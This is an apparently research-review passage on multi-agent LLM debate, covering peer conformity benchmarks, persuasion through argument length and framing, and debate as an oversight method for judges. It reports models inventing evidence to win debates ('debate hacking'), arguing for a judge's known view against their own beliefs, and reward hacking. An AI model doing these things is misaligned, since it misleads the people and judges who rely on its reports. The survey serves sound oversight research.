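A model can also be influenced by how its peers behaved in earlier rounds. Two benchmarks, BenchForm and KAIROS, test this with peers that give answers but no arguments, so a model that gives in is responding to how many peers disagree with it or to their reputation.

BenchForm comes from Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*. Each item is a multiple-choice question, mostly about logic or language, from a pool of 3,299. Six other agents all give the same answer, and the tested model answers last. Weng and colleagues vary whether the peers are right and whether the model has seen them answer earlier questions:

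| Version | Peers in earlier rounds | Peers in the final round | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No earlier rounds | No peers | Baseline |
| Correct Guidance | No earlier rounds | Right | Not scored |
| Wrong Guidance | No earlier rounds | Wrong | 23.5% |
| Trust | Right | Wrong | 31.3% |
| Doubt | Wrong | Right | 47.2% |

The last column shows the average "conformity rate" of five large models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This is the harmful switch rate measured from the Raw version. (For Correct Guidance, "conformity rate" means the beneficial switch rate.) A second score, the "independence rate", is the share of initially correct answers that models keep under both Trust and Doubt.

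In the final round of Doubt, the models abandon the correct answer almost half the time, even though all six peers support it. Calling this conformity is misleading, because the models are rejecting the group's answer. The peers' earlier mistakes probably made their support look like evidence against the answer. The independence rate therefore mixes two opposite failures, trusting peers too much and trusting them too little.

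As the number of earlier rounds rose from one to five, Llama-3-70B's losses grew from 33.9% to 44.4% in the Trust version and from 62.3% to 69.9% in the Doubt version.

KAIROS, from Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, imitates a quiz contest. The experimenters first record the tested model's own answer to a question and estimate its confidence. They then show it some earlier rounds of the contest, followed by the same question with the peers' answers. They vary three things:

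- the number of peers
- how often the peers agreed with the model in earlier rounds, from 0% to 100%
- whether each peer now supports the model's answer or opposes it, and how plausible the opposing answer is

The scores are accuracy, its relative change from the model's accuracy when answering alone, "resistance" (the share of correct answers kept) and "utility" (the rate of beneficial switches). The test set has 3,000 questions on reasoning, knowledge, common sense and creative problem-solving.

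Past agreement made Qwen2.5-14B much easier to mislead. When its peers had never agreed with it, the model kept 67.5% of its correct answers against a plausible wrong alternative and 73.6% against an implausible one. When they had always agreed with it, these figures fell to 54.0% and 51.2%, so implausible answers were no longer easier to resist. Past agreement is a poor guide to whom to trust, because a peer that shared all of the model's past mistakes would count as fully trustworthy.

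In Song and colleagues' "oppose-hard" condition, when a model starts out wrong, its peers offer a different wrong answer, so there is no correction to accept. The models fixed few wrong answers in this condition, but that doesn't support Song and colleagues' conclusion that models struggle with subtle corrections. When peers did supply the right answer, Qwen2.5-14B fixed 67.1% of its errors with peers that had never agreed with it and 72.5% with peers that always had.

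### How long and in what style they argue

To test the effect of argument length, Ko and colleagues let one adversarial agent write up to three paragraphs while its four honest peers wrote one sentence each. Every agent used Qwen2.5-14B. When the adversarial agent's argument grew from about 55 words to about 250, accuracy on story questions where the text stated the answer fell from 81.4% to 71.9% in a set about gender and from 91.4% to 81.2% in a set about race.

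Length had almost no effect elsewhere. When the story didn't contain the answer, so that the right response was "unknown", accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell by no more than 1.7 points in any group of subjects. The difference may arise because, when a question has a clear answer, the wrong answer is sometimes "not enough information", and a long list of doubts can make that response seem careful.

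A longer argument usually contains more reasons, so this experiment can't tell whether listeners respond to the extra reasons or just to the extra text. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Disagreements in Reasoning*, tried to separate the two. They studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and varied what the speaker sent along with its argument:

| Sent with the argument | Listeners persuaded |
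|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The speaker's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Another model's mismatched thinking | 32.4% |

The padding produced more than four-fifths of the gain from real thinking. Zhao and colleagues conclude that coherent reasoning is what makes these models persuasive, but this result suggests that length did most of the work. Content did matter when it clashed with the argument, since mismatched thinking was worse than nothing. (On the MMLU questions in this study, the correct answer was always option A and the speaker always argued for option D. A model's preference for one letter could therefore distort the percentages, though it wouldn't easily explain the differences between conditions.)

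Style had smaller and less consistent effects. Ko and colleagues told three adversarial agents to stress their credibility, use logic or appeal to emotion. None of these styles did extra harm to Qwen2.5-7B, and some slightly helped it. Qwen2.5-14B did worse against appeals to credibility and logic on MMLU-Pro. All three styles lowered its score by up to 7 points on stories that left the answer open, but had no effect when the story stated the answer. The experiment may understate style's effect, because the comparison group was also told to be persuasive, and in some cases to sound authoritative.

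### The listener matters more than the speaker

When one agent persuades another, the speaker may be unusually persuasive or the listener unusually easy to persuade. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) separated these two explanations by pairing models and having them swap roles. It tested seven open-weight models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, on three tasks with two possible answers: judging whether a text is positive or negative, whether it is sarcastic, and whether a common-sense statement is true.

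The listener and its peer first answer each question ten times and explain their answers. The listener then sees one of its own answers alongside the peer's opposing answer and explanation, and chooses again. This also happens ten times. The influence score is the change in the probability that the listener gives the peer's answer. If a listener always answers "sarcastic" on its own, but answers "literal" in seven of ten attempts after reading the peer's response, the score is 0.7.

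Scores above 0.5 were common, and they varied much more between listeners (standard deviation 0.19) than between speakers (0.10). Gemma-3-27B was the easiest to sway, averaging between 0.78 and 0.89 depending on the task, although it was also one of the more persuasive speakers. GPT-OSS-20B averaged only 0.28 as a listener on the sarcasm task. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern on MMLU, where the listener's ability made a large difference and the speaker's made little.

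Laustsen and colleagues found that models with more consistent answers tended to be more susceptible to persuasion, with a rank correlation of 0.61. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave the same sarcasm label in all ten attempts for about 98% of the texts, yet it usually switched after reading a peer's response. The correlation compares whole models, so each model may still give in more easily on the questions it is least sure about.

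Susceptibility also depended on whether the listener could see its original answer. Qwen2.5-72B's susceptibility score was only 0.13 when it listened to Llama-3.3-70B on the sarcasm task, and it often became more attached to its original answer. When the experimenters hid that answer, the score rose to 0.76. The same change made no difference to Llama. Some of the listeners in Ko and colleagues' experiments might therefore have been harder to persuade if they had seen an earlier answer of their own.

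The influence score counts every move towards the peer, including corrections, so a high score isn't necessarily bad. On the sarcasm task, most of the models gave nearly all the texts the same label, although the true labels were split almost evenly. They had many errors to fix, and reading a peer's response improved their results more on this task than on the others. On the easiest task, judging whether texts were positive or negative, it generally made their results worse.

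### Does reasoning protect a model?

Reasoning before answering seems to protect models from a single persuader. Zhao and colleagues tested the same models with their reasoning mode on and off, using only questions the models had first answered correctly. Turning reasoning on lowered the share persuaded by an average of 7.8 percentage points when the persuader sent only an argument, and by 29.7 points when it also sent its thinking. Asking ordinary models to think step by step helped slightly.

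Reasoning offers much less protection against a group. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini was one of the two most resistant listeners in the study that tested a lone argument. When Ko and colleagues gave it five peers, its accuracy on stories about race that left the answer open was 98.6% with two adversarial agents among them, 66.8% with three and 27.8% with five. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in this way, scored 23.7% with five. Ko and colleagues tested a majority, with instructions to combine the agents' views, so the two studies don't really contradict each other.

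The reasoning an agent writes may also come too late to affect its choice. Batra and colleagues stopped agents just after they had read their peers' messages and made them answer immediately. They looked at cases where the agent went on to change its answer, and checked how often the forced answer already matched the new one:

| Model | After reading peers | No-peer control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
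| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half or more of these switches, the agent was already leaning towards its new answer before it wrote any reasoning. Its explanation in those cases probably served to justify that answer, which is a good reason to be wary of the explanations in the bar-fight and break-up examples. But the early choice was easy to disturb. When the experimenters inserted Qwen's reasoning about an unrelated question before the forced answer, the gap between debate and the control shrank from 43.0 points to 4.6.

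These agents were also influenced by their peers' reasoning, not just their answers. For Qwen, a peer's reasoning without its stated answer had more than twice as much influence as the answer without the reasoning (1.31 against 0.59 on the logarithmic scale).

### Where the studies disagree

The clearest conflict is about size. On BenchForm, larger models usually resisted much better. This table gives the share of correct answers each model lost when six peers gave the same wrong answer, with no earlier rounds:

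| Family | 7–8 billion parameters | 70–72 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 95.3% | 28.9% | – |
| Llama 3 | 61.1% | 14.7% | – |
| Llama 3.1 | 35.3% | 9.2% | 10.0% |

The published version of the KAIROS paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, also concludes that larger models are more resilient, but Laustsen and colleagues found that size didn't reliably predict which models would give up a correct answer.

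Differences in scoring and tasks probably explain much of this. BenchForm counts only the correct answers a model gives up, and a larger model may keep more of these because it has the knowledge to support them. The influence score also counts wrong answers, which a model with more knowledge should give up. Knowledge is also less useful for spotting sarcasm in a short text than for solving a logic puzzle. The choice of models matters too. Llama-3.1-8B lost only slightly more correct answers than Qwen2-72B, a model nine times its size, and increasing Llama 3.1 from 70 to 405 billion parameters didn't help.

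The studies also seem to disagree about the effect of explanations. Batra and colleagues found that a peer's reasoning adds to its influence. But when Laustsen and colleagues removed explanations from the sarcasm task, Llama swayed Qwen2.5-72B more easily, and Qwen's score rose from 0.13 to 0.53. This is probably because they removed the listener's own explanation as well as the peer's, while Batra and colleagues left the listener's earlier response in place. Qwen then had only two conflicting labels to choose between. Llama's score fell from 0.53 to 0.45, as it would if Qwen's explanations had been helping to persuade it.

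## Can a judge be misled by how a debate is argued?

Judges can be misled by how a debate is argued. In an experiment with 369 people, judges shifted towards whichever side argued in a slanted style, even though both sides had the same true facts. This is a problem for judged debate, which assumes that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one. Other evidence supports this assumption, since judges who hear two sides usually do better than judges who hear only one.

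The premise of debate, which goes back to Irving and colleagues, holds only if the honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument and the judge can recognise it. Strategic framing makes both harder, because there may be no false statement to expose.

### Early evidence for the premise

In the first tests with human judges, debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve accuracy on QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported better results with longer debates, in which people argued freely, quoted the text and answered the judge's questions.

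Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then made this work with models as debaters. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for opposing answers to a question about it. The judge saw the debate but not the story. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. These are the judges' accuracies:

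| Help available | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%, so the model judges were only slightly better than completely trusting.

Khan and colleagues also made the speakers more persuasive, mainly by generating several drafts of each argument and using the one that a model rated most likely to convince the judge. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate when they heard from a single adviser. Greater persuasiveness therefore helped speakers arguing for the correct answer more than those arguing for a wrong one, as the premise predicts, but only when an opponent could reply.

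This experiment limited how much the debaters could mislead the judge. A program checked every quotation against the story, and the judge had instructions to trust only quotations that matched. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater could invent a different version of the story and the judge would have no way of knowing.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested model judges on nine sets of questions and found that debate beat the single adviser on all of them. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but on maths, logic and general knowledge it helped a little or not at all. Much of debate's early success may therefore have come from debaters passing on hidden information, which is easier than helping a judge see through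 a bad argument.

Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend. Judges found a model that argued alone equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or a wrong one. When the model faced an opponent, judges became much better at rejecting its wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting its right ones.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People often judge arguments about subjects they already have strong views on. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, before and after hearing from either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

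The advantage was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and only 4.7 points among sceptics, which could be chance. The mainstream group's results show what an opponent adds. This table compares debate with the sessions in which the adviser contradicted the judge's first answer, using counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Mainstream judges | Adviser who disagreed | Debate |
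|---|---|---|
| Correct judges who switched to the wrong answer | 46 of 76 (61%) | 20 of 149 (13%) |
| Wrong judges who switched to the correct answer | 31 of 40 (78%) | 36 of 83 (43%) |

A mistaken adviser talked most of these judges out of a correct answer, and adding an opponent prevented most of that harm. But the opponent also prevented many corrections, because a judge who started with the wrong answer heard a defence of it as well as the case against it. Debate did better overall because the adviser was wrong about half the time. If the adviser were reliable, adding an opponent could easily make the judge do worse.

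The debaters rarely used emotional appeals. They mostly relied on conflicting evidence, according to two models that classified their tactics. The experiment therefore provides little information about debaters who try to win on style.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit for human judges. The study used unfamiliar scientific topics, arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief, and used Claude Opus 4.5 to provide the arguments. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

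The rise probably overstates the benefit. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so people who learned nothing and guessed again would also have improved. Comparing the final scores avoids this problem, but the groups appear small (about 92 and 80 judges, inferred from the percentages), so the nine-point gap between them could be due to chance.

Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance), and that of the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The strongest models had little room to improve, so they are a poor test of whether debate helps a judge that can't answer correctly without it. Gemma's result is more worrying because the model usually answered correctly before reading both sides but did no better than guessing afterward.

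Using several human judges seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it. Letting human judges discuss the debate with one another did not help, and forcing a panel of identical models to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

### Slanted accounts of the same facts

Liu and colleagues test style more directly, with 68 debates about four detective stories. Each story has one plain debate, and the other 64 debates are framed versions. In a framed version, one side did one of four things: it made a favourable claim early to influence how judges read the rest (anchoring), reasoned badly from the facts, used jargon, or argued at greater length. The framed side accused the real culprit as often as it accused the wrong person. The 369 judges each read one debate and earned a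 bonus if they named the real culprit.

Judgments shifted 8.6 percentage points towards the framed side, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. If A is the side that speaks first and B the side that speaks second, the shift is

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{judge picks A} \mid \text{A framed}) - P(\text{judge picks A} \mid \text{B framed})\right]$$

When the first speaker used framing, 67% of judges sided with the first speaker. When the second speaker used it, 50% did. Moving the framing from one side to the other therefore changed the result by 17 points, and half of that is the estimated effect of adding framing to one side of a plain debate. (The small difference from 8.6 comes from rounding.)

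No single kind of framing had a significant effect by itself:

| Framing | Shift towards the framed side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Bad reasoning | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

Each kind had at most about 80 judges, so these intervals are wide, and the four estimates are too close to rank. Length seems to have the strongest effect, but the longer arguments also included an extra supporting reason, so some of that effect may come from content. Bad reasoning is a borderline case of strategic framing, since an opponent could point out the mistake even if every stated fact is true.

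In these debates, though, the opponent could not respond to the framing, because Liu and colleagues rewrote only the framed side's speeches and kept the other side's from the plain debate. This made the comparison cleaner, but nobody told the judge when an argument was padded or a technical term added nothing. An opponent who could point this out might reduce the framing's effect.

The researchers' selection of debates probably increased the effect. They tested each framed debate on six model judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the framed side and none moved away. They regenerated each rejected debate until it passed. The 8.6 points therefore come from framing that had already worked on a model, and a typical attempt would probably have a smaller effect. However, training a debater to win would involve similar selection, so the estimate may still be relevant to using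 debate in training.

The judges also found these cases hard. They were correct 63% of the time when the true accusation came first and 41% when it came second, an average of about 52%. People who can't settle a question on the evidence have more reason to rely on style, so framing might matter less in a debate where the judge can check the important claims.

The difference between 63% and 41% may not be due to an advantage for speaking first. The true accusation came first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, so the first two stories may have been easier to solve.

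Judges who recognised the framing seemed less affected by it. The 88 people who correctly identified the framed side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But they identified it after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected a side may be more inclined to call it biased. Judges who said they had relied on physical evidence were also right more often (77%, against 46% for the rest). That suggests a checklist might help, though people who solved the case may just have had better evidence to mention.

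Framing helped both true and false accusations in this design. The experiment therefore shows that a debater can gain votes without having a better case, but not that framing favours false accusations. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tactics to use, so the experiment doesn't show whether models would learn them in training.

### An emotive falsehood against a neutral truth

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, gave a model judge two short answers to a question from TruthfulQA, one explaining the correct answer neutrally and the other defending a false answer in confident, emotional language. For example, one side explained that sharks can get cancer, while the other insisted that their unique immune systems prevent it. Neither side could reply to the other. The same model wrote and judged both answers, and the experiment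 covered five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

The main score is the persuasion override rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer:

$$\text{POR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is 1 if the judge is wrong on question $i$ and 0 if it is right. The confidence-weighted version gives more weight to verdicts in which the judge has more confidence, $c_i$:

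$$\text{CW-POR} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Suppose a judge makes one error with confidence 0.9 and gives three correct verdicts with confidence 0.5. The plain rate is 1 out of 4, or 25%. The weighted rate is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5} = \frac{0.9}{2.4} = 37.5\%$$

The weighted rate is higher because the judge was surest when it was wrong. In general,

$$\text{CW-POR} = \text{POR} \times \frac{\text{average confidence when wrong}}{\text{average confidence overall}}$$

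If the judge has the same confidence in every verdict, the fraction equals 1 and the two scores are identical. A judge that is wrong a quarter of the time scores 25% on both, whether its confidence is always 0.3 or always 0.99. The weighted score therefore does not detect uniform overconfidence, though readers might expect it to.

The weighted error rate can also rise when the errors haven't changed. If the judge in the example had confidence 0.9 in all four verdicts, its weighted rate would be 25%. Lowering its confidence in the three correct verdicts to 0.5 raises the rate to 37.5%, even though its confidence in the wrong verdict is still 0.9.

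The Brier score, which Khan's and Rahman's groups used for their human judges, does detect uniform overconfidence. It is the average squared difference between the judge's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A judge that is right 75% of the time scores 0.19 if its confidence is always 0.75 and 0.25 if it is always 0.99.

Agarwal and Khanna's confidence measure has another problem. They multiply the judge's own rating by a probability based on how likely the model is to name each answer. A rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. But they always use the probability of the answer that is more likely in a separate test. If the judge picks the false answer and the true one is more likely in that test, the formula counts a high probability for the true answer as confidence in the false one.

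For most models, the weighted rate was lowest when each answer was limited to about 90 to 120 words. Very short answers may leave out facts the judge needs, while long ones may give the emotive side more room to persuade. Most models also did worse on questions that TruthfulQA doesn't classify as adversarial, so they can make confident mistakes even on questions that look harmless.

These results can't show how much emotive style contributed, because the false answer was always emotive and the true answer always neutral. Suppose a judge picks the false answer 30% of the time in these debates, but would pick it 10% of the time if both answers were neutral. The style would then account for 20 points. If that second rate were also 30%, the style would have had no effect, and if it were 40%, the style would have made the false answer less convincing.

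Some of the judges may have believed the false answer from the start. TruthfulQA focuses on common misconceptions, and the researchers don't report how the judges answer before reading either argument. The "override" score may therefore include errors that involved no persuasion. A better test would use each style to argue for both the true and the false answer, as Liu and colleagues did, and would also record the judge's answer before it reads the arguments.

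### Does it matter what the debaters believe?

A debater arguing for a wrong answer may believe it. It then isn't lying, so the judge gets no help from any difficulty that lying causes. Carro, Mester and colleagues studied this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), using 145 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They treated a position as a model's belief if the model kept choosing it when they repeated and reworded the question. Four models then debated one another, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

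All four debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this to support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It could also mean that the debaters and the judge tended to share opinions. When both sides spoke at the same time, the judge chose the same position in 84.5% of its verdicts on a given question, regardless of which models were arguing. A debater that agreed with the judge would then win more often even if belief had no effect on how well it argued.

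A second result fits this explanation. GPT-5-chat compared arguments each model wrote for and against its own belief, and generally rated those against it as clearer and more relevant. If these ratings are right, the arguments for a model's own belief won more often despite generally being less clear and relevant.

Models also argued against their own beliefs to win. When Carro and colleagues described a judge who held the opposite view, the models often chose to argue for the judge's side. They rarely switched without a description of the judge. If both debaters know what the judge thinks, the judge may never hear a good case for the other side.

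When debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often in almost every pairing. The second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument and had the last word. Having both sides write at the same time removes this advantage, and showing the judge each debate in both orders helps cancel any remaining preference for the side that appears first or second in the transcript.

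### When debate leaves the judge worse off

The most negative results come from *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), in which models were asked to find errors in other models' responses. In competitive debate, one agent argued that a response contained an error and the other argued that it didn't. The judge used the same model as the first debater.

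They mainly report F2, a score that combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged responses that really contain an error) with recall $R$ (the share of errors that the judge flags). It gives more weight to recall:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

This table gives average F2 over ten runs, as a percentage. In the collaborative version, debaters try to add missing evidence and concede good points instead of trying to win:

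| First debater and judge | Second debater | Better debater alone | Competitive debate | Collaborative debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate did much worse than the better debater alone in every comparison. Debaters invented evidence, misread the task's requirements in their own favour and made overconfident claims. Chen and colleagues call this "debate hacking".

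F2 may make the damage look larger than it is, because it weights recall more heavily than precision. If 60% of the responses contain an error, a judge that flags every response scores 88%. A debater who always argues that the response is fine makes the judge flag less often, which lowers F2 even if some of the debater's objections are reasonable. But this can't explain the whole drop, because F1, which weights precision and recall equally, also fell. In the worst case, with GPT-4o mini as judge and DeepSeek-R1 as its opponent, F1 was 32.3%, compared with 74.9% for GPT-4o mini alone.

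Chen and colleagues explain the failure with game theory. If a judge ignores the debaters, nothing they say can affect who wins, so they have no reason to say anything informative, and the judge is then right to ignore them. The debate can get stuck in this state, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, so competition alone can't guarantee that debate will work better than no debate.

Their proof also ranks collaborative debate above competitive debate, but it compares the best equilibrium of collaborative debate with the worst equilibrium of competitive debate. It also assumes that collaborative debaters want to inform the judge. The proof doesn't rule out informative competitive debates like those in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

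Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had more success with a similar task. One copy of a model proposed a solution, a second copy said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The last column gives the change in macro-F1 (F1 averaged over correct and incorrect solutions) compared with a judge who heard only from the proposer:

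| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although the one for Qwen shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. These gains came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken. With only five pairings, this explanation is tentative.

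The two studies may differ partly because Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer. If a fairly accurate critic can choose its side, its objection is a sign that something is wrong. In Chen and colleagues' competitive debates, one side objected to every response and the other defended it, so the judge could learn only from the content of their arguments, where framing and false evidence can do the most harm.

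In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a single independent critique gave the judge nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. This is evidence against the idea that a longer exchange gradually exposes a bad argument, though rebuttals might still be useful in training, where debaters can learn to expect them.

These experiments all used debate to reach a verdict, not to train the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied training with a model as judge and reports that debate reduced reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task properly. Even though the problems had final answers that could be right or wrong, critics seemed to learn to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots much more easily than they learned to convince the judge of the true solution after a flawed one. According to the paper,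 a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one on questions without a clear answer.

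## Would the answer have changed without the other agents?

Agents often change their answers even without the other agents. In the most detailed test so far, GPT-4o agents changed 37% of their answers to disputed questions when the experimenters asked them to reconsider but showed them nothing from the other agents. Peers still had an effect, since many agents that kept their answers when alone changed them after seeing what the others had said. Counting the answers that change during a debate doesn't separate the changes caused by other agents from those that would have happened anyway.

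### Why a changed answer doesn't prove persuasion

Some answers change through random variation alone, even when a model's temperature (how much randomness goes into its choice of words) is set to zero. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, asked GPT-4o each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions three times in identical words. Its answers differed on 62 of the questions.

A request to think again can also change an answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Laban and colleagues had ten models classify something and then asked them "are you sure?" The models changed 46% of their answers. The question hints at a mistake but offers no argument or alternative answer. Every round of peer debate includes a milder version of this request, since agents have to give an updated answer.

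Even a switch to a peer's answer could be a coincidence. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so an agent that changes its answer by chance will often switch to one a peer has already given.

With a no-peer control, the effect of the peers can be measured as a difference between two rates:

$$\text{peer effect} = P(\text{switch to a peer's answer} \mid \text{peers shown}) - P(\text{switch to the same answer} \mid \text{peers hidden})$$

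Bertalanič and Fortuna used a no-peer control to compare the accuracy of whole teams, while Hao and colleagues used one to sort individual answers by what probably changed them.

### Three versions of the second round

Hao and colleagues had five GPT-4o agents answer 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions separately. The agents disagreed on 1,040 of these, which gave 5,200 first answers to study. Each agent then reconsidered each disputed question under three conditions, starting from the same first answer every time:

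- alone, seeing only the question and its own earlier answer
- with the answers of its four peers
- with its peers' answers and their reasoning

Their strict definition of conformity has two parts. The agent must keep its answer when it reconsiders alone, and it must switch to a peer's answer when it sees the peers' answers without their reasons. The 5,200 first answers divide up like this:

| What the agent did | Answers | Share |
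|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Stable alone, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing the answers (strict conformity) | 960 | 18.5% |
| Adopted a peer's answer only after reading the reasons too | 487 | 9.4% |
| Kept its answer throughout | 1,687 | 32.4% |
| Other | 143 | 2.8% |

Agents adopted a peer's answer 2,141 times in the answers-only condition, but in 1,181 of those cases the same agent had also changed its answer when alone. The remaining 960 cases count as strict conformity and make up 29.30% of the 3,277 answers that were stable alone. Excluding answers that also changed alone reduces the number of harmful switches from 501 to 295.

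Peers may still have influenced the agents' answers in the 1,181 excluded cases. An agent that was going to change its answer anyway might have chosen its new answer because a peer had given it.

### Did the peers help or harm?

Of the 960 conforming switches, 349 were beneficial and 295 were harmful. The other 316, about a third, went from one wrong answer to another and so had no effect on accuracy.

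These totals understate how well the agents recognised correct answers. Every agent that started with the correct answer saw at least one wrong alternative, because Hao and colleagues used only questions with disagreement. But an agent that started out wrong could adopt the correct answer only if a peer had given it. Of the 1,811 wrong answers that were stable alone, 891 had no correct peer, and only 205 had a correct majority among the four peers. The beneficial switch rate was 19.3% across all 1,811, but 37.9% across the 920 with at least one correct peer. The harmful switch rate was 20.1%.

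That comparison still isn't fair, because agents with the correct answer more often had peers who shared it, and this support made them less likely to switch. So Hao and colleagues also compared agents with the same amount of support:

| Peers who shared the agent's answer | Harmful, answers only | Beneficial, answers only | Harmful, with reasons | Beneficial, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
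| 0 | 68.4% | 60.1% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 47.9% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 34.0% | 24.9% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 18.9% | 6.5% | 14.8% |
| Weighted average | 24.4% | 33.1% | 32.1% | 40.4% |

The last row applies the same weights to every column, based on how common each level of support was among all the agents in the comparison. For harmful switches with answers only, the calculation is

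$$0.116 \times 68.4 + 0.192 \times 41.6 + 0.258 \times 22.4 + 0.435 \times 6.3 \approx 24.4$$

At equal levels of support, agents were eight or nine percentage points more likely to accept a correction than to give up a correct answer. This is modest evidence that they can tell good answers from bad ones. The questions they first got wrong were probably also harder, which would make this a conservative estimate.

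The exception is an agent whose answer no other agent shares. When such an agent was correct, it gave up its answer in 94 of 98 cases after reading its peers' reasons. This rarely changes the outcome of a vote, since one agent out of five seldom wins, but it leaves no agent that could correct the others.

A separate experiment confirmed that the peers' answers caused some of the changes. Hao and colleagues took 250 questions that an agent had answered wrongly and would not correct on its own, then varied only the answers its peers gave. The agent's accuracy rose with each increase in support for the correct answer.

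Individual agents became more accurate after reading their peers' reasons, but the group's majority vote did not. It was correct on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions whether the agents reconsidered alone or with full reasons, because some majorities improved while as many got worse. The version with reasons also used 57% more tokens. Among the 487 agents that switched answers only after reading reasons, 166 switches were harmful and 146 were beneficial.

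### One wrong answer, presented four ways

Hao and colleagues next tested what makes a wrong answer persuasive. They told an agent that its previous answer had been the correct one, then showed it a message from a single peer supporting a particular wrong answer. The message took one of four forms, and the table gives the share of agents that chose the wrong answer:

| The peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
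|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and generic text that doesn't address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and a plausible but wrong explanation | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

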